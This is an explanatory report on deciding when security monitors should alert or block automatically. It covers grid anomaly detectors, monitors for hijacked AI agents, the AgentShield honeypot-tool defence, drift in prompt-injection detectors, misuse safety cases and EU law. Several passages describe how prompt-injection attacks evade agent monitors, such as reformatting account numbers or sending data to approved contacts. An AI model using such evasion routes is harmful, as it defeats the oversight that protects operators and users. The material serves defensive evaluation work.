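In one comparison, the detector caught 96.2% of altered batches and rejected 2.2% of clean ones. If 1 batch in 1,000 were altered, about 4% of its rejections would be correct. A person can't do anything useful in 16 milliseconds, and a mistaken repair usually changes little, so there is a case for automatic repair even though such a monitor should only advise under the common rule. Shi and colleagues found that repair made the forecast noticeably worse in only 2.1% of cases.

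That figure rose to 9.7% during rare events, when the customer's history contained few similar periods. Mistaken repairs can therefore do more harm during a heatwave, when an accurate forecast is most valuable. Most of the repaired batches in these tests had probably been altered, so the harm could be different in real use, where most would be clean.

The slower part protects virtual power plants, businesses that pool many small sources of power, such as batteries and solar panels, and trade on their behalf. Its AI agent, built on Claude Code, searches the logs of many devices for four known kinds of attack. The agent must cite the time, device and log line behind each finding, and the system drops any finding whose citation doesn't match the log. The agent can recommend a response but can't carry it out.

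Shi and colleagues tested the agent on simulated logs from 30 days of grid operation, with 18 periods that contained an attack and 180 that did not:

| Auditor | Attacks caught (of 18) | False alerts (of 180) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 11 | 8 | 58% |
| Language model, single pass | 13 | 16 | 45% |
| Planning agent without examples | 9 | 12 | 43% |
| Planning agent with examples and citation check | 14 | 5 | 74% |

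The final version raised one false alert every six days, few enough for any team to review. It caught all seven attacks modelled on Industroyer, the malware that attackers used to cause a blackout in 2016, but only two of the four in which the attacker gradually falsified measurements. It detected 78% of attacks overall, but because the test included only 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%.

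The precision of 74% also depends on attacks occurring in 9% of the periods. If they occurred in 1 in 1,000, precision would be under 3%. The agent considers only the kinds of attack on its list, so a new kind might produce no alert.

The design requires a person to validate each report before anyone acts on it, but the experiment didn't test this step. People approved the agent's plan before each analysis, and the researchers then scored its findings against the known attacks. We therefore don't know how often an operator would recognise the five false alerts or wrongly dismiss some of the 14 real ones. The citations should make that judgment easier, since the operator can go straight to the log line. But they prove only that the line exists, and the agent may still have misread it.

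### Why the sectors chose differently

Here are the monitors in order of the share of their flags that proved right:

| Monitor | Flags that proved right | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gun detector, after Omnilert's own review | Under 1% needed police | School staff review |
| Money-laundering monitors | About 4% led to a report | Investigators review |
| Epic's sepsis model in 2021 | 12% | Clinicians review |
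| Card-fraud checks | About 20% | Automatic decline |
| OpenAI's image classifier at fal, highest scores | 72% | Reviewers check |
| Grid auditing agent, in simulation | 74% | Operators validate |
| Grid input detector, in tests | 97% | Automatic repair |

Each row defines "right" differently, and the two grid figures would be much lower with realistic base rates. Even so, precision alone doesn't seem to determine which systems act automatically. Banks automatically decline payments using systems that are right about 20% of the time, while a person still has to review the output of a classifier and an auditing agent that are right more than 70% of the time.

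The two automatic responses have to happen faster than a person could act, and their mistakes do little harm. A customer can retry a payment, and a grid operator gets a slightly different forecast. A report of child abuse or an order to shut down grid equipment is much harder to reverse. These decisions can also wait a little, especially if the operator takes a milder step in the meantime. For example, a platform can hide a flagged image immediately and have someone review it before reporting the user.

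Review is also more useful when the reviewer can get information the monitor doesn't have. A doctor can examine the patient, and an investigator can look into a customer's business. For a card payment, the customer has the missing information, so the bank asks them directly and doesn't need an analyst.

Gun detection is the hardest of these cases, because the threat is immediate and the usual response is dangerous. A two-minute review is fairly short compared with the six minutes the police took to arrive, so it makes sense to review an alert before calling them. A school could also respond to the first flag with something less forceful than armed officers, such as locking its outer doors. If the district's 165 schools received, say, 4,000 alerts in two years, each school would lock its doors about once a month. That would be a nuisance and might frighten some students, but handling a false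 alert safely would no longer depend on 15 people all noticing that it had been cancelled.

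## Testing and justifying a deployment choice

Each operator has to measure the numbers that determine whether a flag should lock a school's doors or decline a payment. A vendor's figures are a poor substitute, because precision depends on the operator's traffic and the value of an alert depends on the operator's reviewers.

### What the operator has to show

To justify using a monitor only for alerts, an operator should show that flagged events are harmful more often than unflagged ones, and that reviewers can tell which flags are real and act before an attacker has done most of the harm. Del Rosario's advice to use his model for alerts does not meet the first requirement. Before letting a monitor block, the operator also needs to know the precision just above the blocking threshold, how much damage a wrongful block does, and how quickly staff can undo one.

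Suppose a large company's AI agents run 10,000 long sessions a day, and a monitor looks for sessions that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions. A hijacking costs the company $20,000 on average, stopping a harmless session costs $100 and a review costs $13.

### Shadow mode on live traffic

The company first runs the monitor in shadow mode for a month, with its existing protections still on. Investigators then take as long as they need to label every flag, and respond to any real attack they find:

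| Score | Flags | Real hijackings | Precision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 150 | 6 | 4% | 1.5% to 8.5% |
| Between the two thresholds | 1,650 | 8 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.0% |

A month in shadow mode is long enough to include payroll runs and monthly backups, but not the rush at the end of the financial year. Shadow mode also can't show how people behave once the monitor starts to act. Employees may find ways around a block, and a blocked attacker learns something about what the monitor detects.

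### What a clean test proves

Some monitors raise no false alarms when their developers test them. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is q, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate of about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n. These bounds don't hold if the operator keeps adjusting the monitor and retesting until a test produces no false alarms, because with enough tries that is likely to happen by chance.

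*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports no false alarms in 485 runs. The system sets traps for hijacked AI agents by adding fake tools, with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", and planting fake passwords and keys. It also checks the details of each action against a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts. It makes these checks before the tool runs, so an operator could use it to block actions.

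The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the true false-positive rate. Rassul and Rashid use a different formula and get 0.79%. Both figures assume independent runs, but the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each. If the repeats of a task always gave the same result, the test would amount to 97 runs and the bound would be about 3%. All the runs used one model, GPT-4o-mini, on one benchmark.

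AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against that model, or 91%. If 1 session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would be about 3% with a false-positive rate of 3%, about 13% with a rate of 0.6%, and close to 100% with a rate of zero. The test results are consistent with all three false-positive rates, which could call for different responses.

There is a good argument for blocking calls to the fake tools that doesn't depend on the number of runs. No ordinary task requires a tool with a name like that, so an agent that calls one has almost certainly gone wrong. The list of approved values can flag legitimate actions, such as the first payment to a new supplier. It also produced most of the detections on GPT-4o-mini (120, against 15 for the fake tools). An operator could reasonably block when an agent calls a fake tool, and hold the action for a quick check when a value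 is missing from the list.

### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

The company also needs to know what its own monitor misses. Its investigators read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, which takes about 500 hours, and find no hijackings. By the 3/n rule, up to 1 in 1,000 unflagged sessions could still be hijacked, or about 300 over the month, compared with the 14 the monitor caught.

Simulated attacks give a tighter estimate. The company stages 125 hijackings, and the monitor flags 100 (80%). If real hijackings are like the simulated ones, the monitor missed only three or four during the month. The company can claim to catch most attacks of the kinds it simulated, but it has little evidence about other kinds.

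A monitor's misses matter less when a company is choosing between alerting and blocking than when it is deciding whether the monitor justifies removing another protection. Neither alerting nor blocking helps with an event that the monitor doesn't flag.

### A trial with reviewers

Next, the company tests the reviewers and the monitor together by mixing the 100 simulated attacks the monitor flagged into a month's ordinary alerts, without telling the reviewers which are simulated. The reviewers recognise 80 of the 100 and wrongly confirm 10% of harmless sessions as attacks. They usually act after a fifth of the harm has been done. The monitor and reviewers together therefore catch 80 of the 125 simulated attacks, or 64%.

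This result is probably slightly better than reviewers would achieve in normal work. The simulations make attacks about eight times as common as usual among the alerts, and people are better at finding targets when targets are more common. The company should also have some reviewers work without seeing the monitor's verdict, since Bono's trial showed that a wrong verdict can mislead them.

With these figures, an alert is the cheapest response when precision is between about 0.2% and 1.1%. The company should therefore alert on the lower band of scores, where precision is within that range, and block the higher band, where precision is above it. The plausible range for the higher band's precision starts at 1.5%, which leaves some margin for error.

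### Limited blocking with appeals

The company starts blocking in one department, where it chooses at random whether each flag in the higher band triggers a block or an alert. Blocks expire after an hour, and the system can make no more than 20 a day. Even if the company extended this trial to all its staff, a month would bring only about three real attacks in each group, too few to compare losses. But it would also bring about 70 wrongful blocks, enough to learn what they cost. If each costs more than about $350, rather than the expected $100, the company should go back to alerts.

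Appeals undercount wrongful blocks because some people will wait for the hour to pass instead of appealing. At 4% precision, 144 of 150 blocks are wrong. If 30 people appeal and all of them win, the company might conclude that 20% of its blocks are wrong, when the true figure is 96%. Since there are only about five blocks a day, staff can review every one.

Blocking may still be the right choice. Over a month, blocking would cost about $16,000 in reviews and wrongful blocks, while alerting on the same 150 flags would cost about $47,000, mostly from hijackings that reviewers miss or catch late.

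### Drift and attackers who adapt

Test results go out of date when the traffic changes, which engineers call drift. Rassul and Rashid give an extreme example. They tested ProtectAI's DeBERTa v2, a widely available detector of prompt injections, in three languages:

| Language | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.6% | 2.1% | 21 |
| Arabic | 74.4% | 75.0% | 1.0 |
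| Kurdish | 97.6% | 97.5% | 1.0 |

If a company tested this detector in English and then opened an office in Erbil, the detector would flag nearly everything there, so its flags would not help staff tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The test used only 177 harmless prompts across all languages, but the gap between languages is too large to be due to chance.

A sudden change in the number of flags is an early sign of drift. The imagined company expects about 60 flags a day, and random variation would usually stay between about 45 and 75. If the monitor raised 90 a day for a week, something would have changed, and staff would have to read a sample of the flags to learn whether it was the attackers, the agents or the employees.

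Attackers also change their methods to avoid detection. Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks designed to evade AgentShield, some of which assumed full knowledge of its defences, and ran them 1,728 times across four models. They report that none evaded detection on the two commercial models. But one of those models refused every attack, so the result rests on 43 successful attacks against the other. By the 3/n rule, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 7%, or higher because many of the 43 were repeats. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks evaded detection, some because a model put spaces in a bank account number, which then no longer matched the list exactly.

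These gaps are easy to fix, but an attacker who emails stolen data to an approved contact would avoid all of AgentShield's traps. Rassul and Rashid also cite a study by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who knew the defence bypassed all 12 systems tested, with success rates above 90%.

Blocking can make a monitor less accurate, because attackers learn from each block which attempt failed. An alert gives them no such feedback until someone acts on it. The company should therefore repeat its attack tests after it starts blocking, and let the testers see each result and try again.

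### A written justification

The company can record its reasoning in a page or two:

| Element | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Blocking above the high threshold and alerting between the thresholds costs less than the alternatives |
| Evidence | A month in shadow mode, 3,000 unflagged sessions, 125 simulated attacks, a reviewer trial and limited blocking |
| Assumptions | A hijacking costs about $20,000 and a wrongful block about $100; real attacks resemble the simulated ones |
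| Review capacity | Two reviewers with 12 productive hours a day for 10 hours of alerts; average time to a decision about 33 minutes |
| When to block more | Reviewers fall so far behind that attackers do four-fifths of the harm first |
| When to return to alerts | 300 blocks in a row prove harmless, the daily cap is reached, or a wrongful block costs over $350 |
| When to test again | The company adds a model, tool or language, or the flag rate changes sharply |
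| Person in charge | The head of security operations, or a named deputy on each shift |

The triggers follow from the earlier figures. After 300 harmless blocks in a row, precision is probably below 1%, where an alert is cheaper than a block. If reviewers act only after four-fifths of the harm is done, an alert is never the cheapest response; blocking is cheapest above a precision of about 0.5%, and doing nothing is cheapest below that. The lower band averages just under 0.5%, so the company should start blocking only the higher-scoring flags in that band. The daily cap limits the damage if an attacker has flooded the queue.

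The person in charge must be able to switch blocking on or off without asking anyone else. At OpenAI in September 2026, more than two hours passed between the start of a human review and the stop. Only people with a role in the decision should receive the alerts. In Baltimore County, a principal acted on an alert that reviewers had cancelled.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help, and in a control case, that safeguards prevent people from getting it.

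*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second form for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. To support this, the developer pays testers to get harmful answers past the safeguards and records how long each answer takes to get. A separate test measures how long a banned user takes to get a new account. A model then combines these delays with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do.

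The imagined company measures the share of attacks caught, while Clymer and colleagues measure the effort an attacker needs. Their measure suits a chatbot better because a user who gets a refusal can try again.

The safeguards in their example also combine several responses. Classifiers block harmful requests and answers immediately. A user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record before the developer takes the step that is hardest to undo, reporting the user to the authorities.

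Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share them. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a method that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month was enough time to respond. But Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily and call their model a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also say the argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests or succeed within days.

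None of the claims in their safety case limits wrongful refusals, so a developer could satisfy them all with a filter that refuses nearly everything. An operator who wants to justify blocking also needs a claim about the harm to innocent users, with its own evidence.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the European Union, the operator may also need a legal reason to act without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud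 prevention and the security of a service as purposes that such a law may serve.

An operator that relies on Article 22's exceptions for contracts or consent must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A fast and genuine appeal after the block can therefore be enough when an exception applies, but otherwise a person has to make the decision.

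Many blocks fall outside the article because refusing one chatbot message or pausing an agent for an hour will rarely affect anyone significantly. Closing an account that someone needs to earn a living probably will affect them significantly.

Courts look at what a human reviewer actually does. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities similarly require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

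The EU's Court of Justice went further later that year, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a monitor's score could count as an automated decision if reviewers confirm almost every alert. An operator who calls a system "alert-only" should therefore record how often reviewers disagree with its alerts, and why.

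These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), in *Assessment of the first draft*, welcomed an early compromise among EU governments that appeared to drop the changes to the article's basic structure. A later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still words the article as a right. Under its explanatory text, a company can rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, so none of this was law, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

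### Human oversight under the AI Act, and a card-payment standard

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

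The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so an automatic block can comply if someone can interrupt the system and reverse its decisions. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most monitors in this field are probably not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and policing, but the entry on credit scoring exempts financial fraud detection. The preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A monitor that judges employees' behaviour could still count as high-risk, so a company that uses agent logs to discipline staff should check.

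The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry.

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card payments to protect their public web applications with an automated tool that either blocks attacks or generates an alert that staff investigate immediately. Even with a good monitor, a team with a two-day backlog of alerts would therefore have to block attacks to comply.

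### Can a required human make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against rules of this kind. Green examined 41 policies and argues that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. He also thinks the rules make matters worse, because a nominal human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. His argument fits well with the behavior of the 1,053 testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

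The reviewer may also take the blame. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If an analyst has 90 seconds for each alert and misses an attack, the company can blame the analyst's mistake instead of its own decision to hire two analysts for a job that needed ten. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who review Gmail account bans "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are now making human review their default safeguard for AI in government.

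The best case for human oversight holds even if people are no more accurate than the monitor on average. A person can find facts that the monitor never receives. A person can also listen to someone who says the system is wrong. That matters even if most complaints fail, because people have reason to resent a decision that nobody will explain or reconsider. A manager who is accountable for the monitor also has a reason to fix it.

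These are good reasons to have people handle appeals, investigate unusual cases and decide when the monitor may block, but much weaker reasons to have someone approve every flag, which leaves little time for that work. They also fail to justify human review if the reviewer lacks the time or authority to change the outcome, as the Dutch judges found in Uber's case.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The reviewer trial described above could supply some of that evidence. Private companies face no such public review, so the people they block usually have to rely on regulators, courts or outside auditors to check the deployment.
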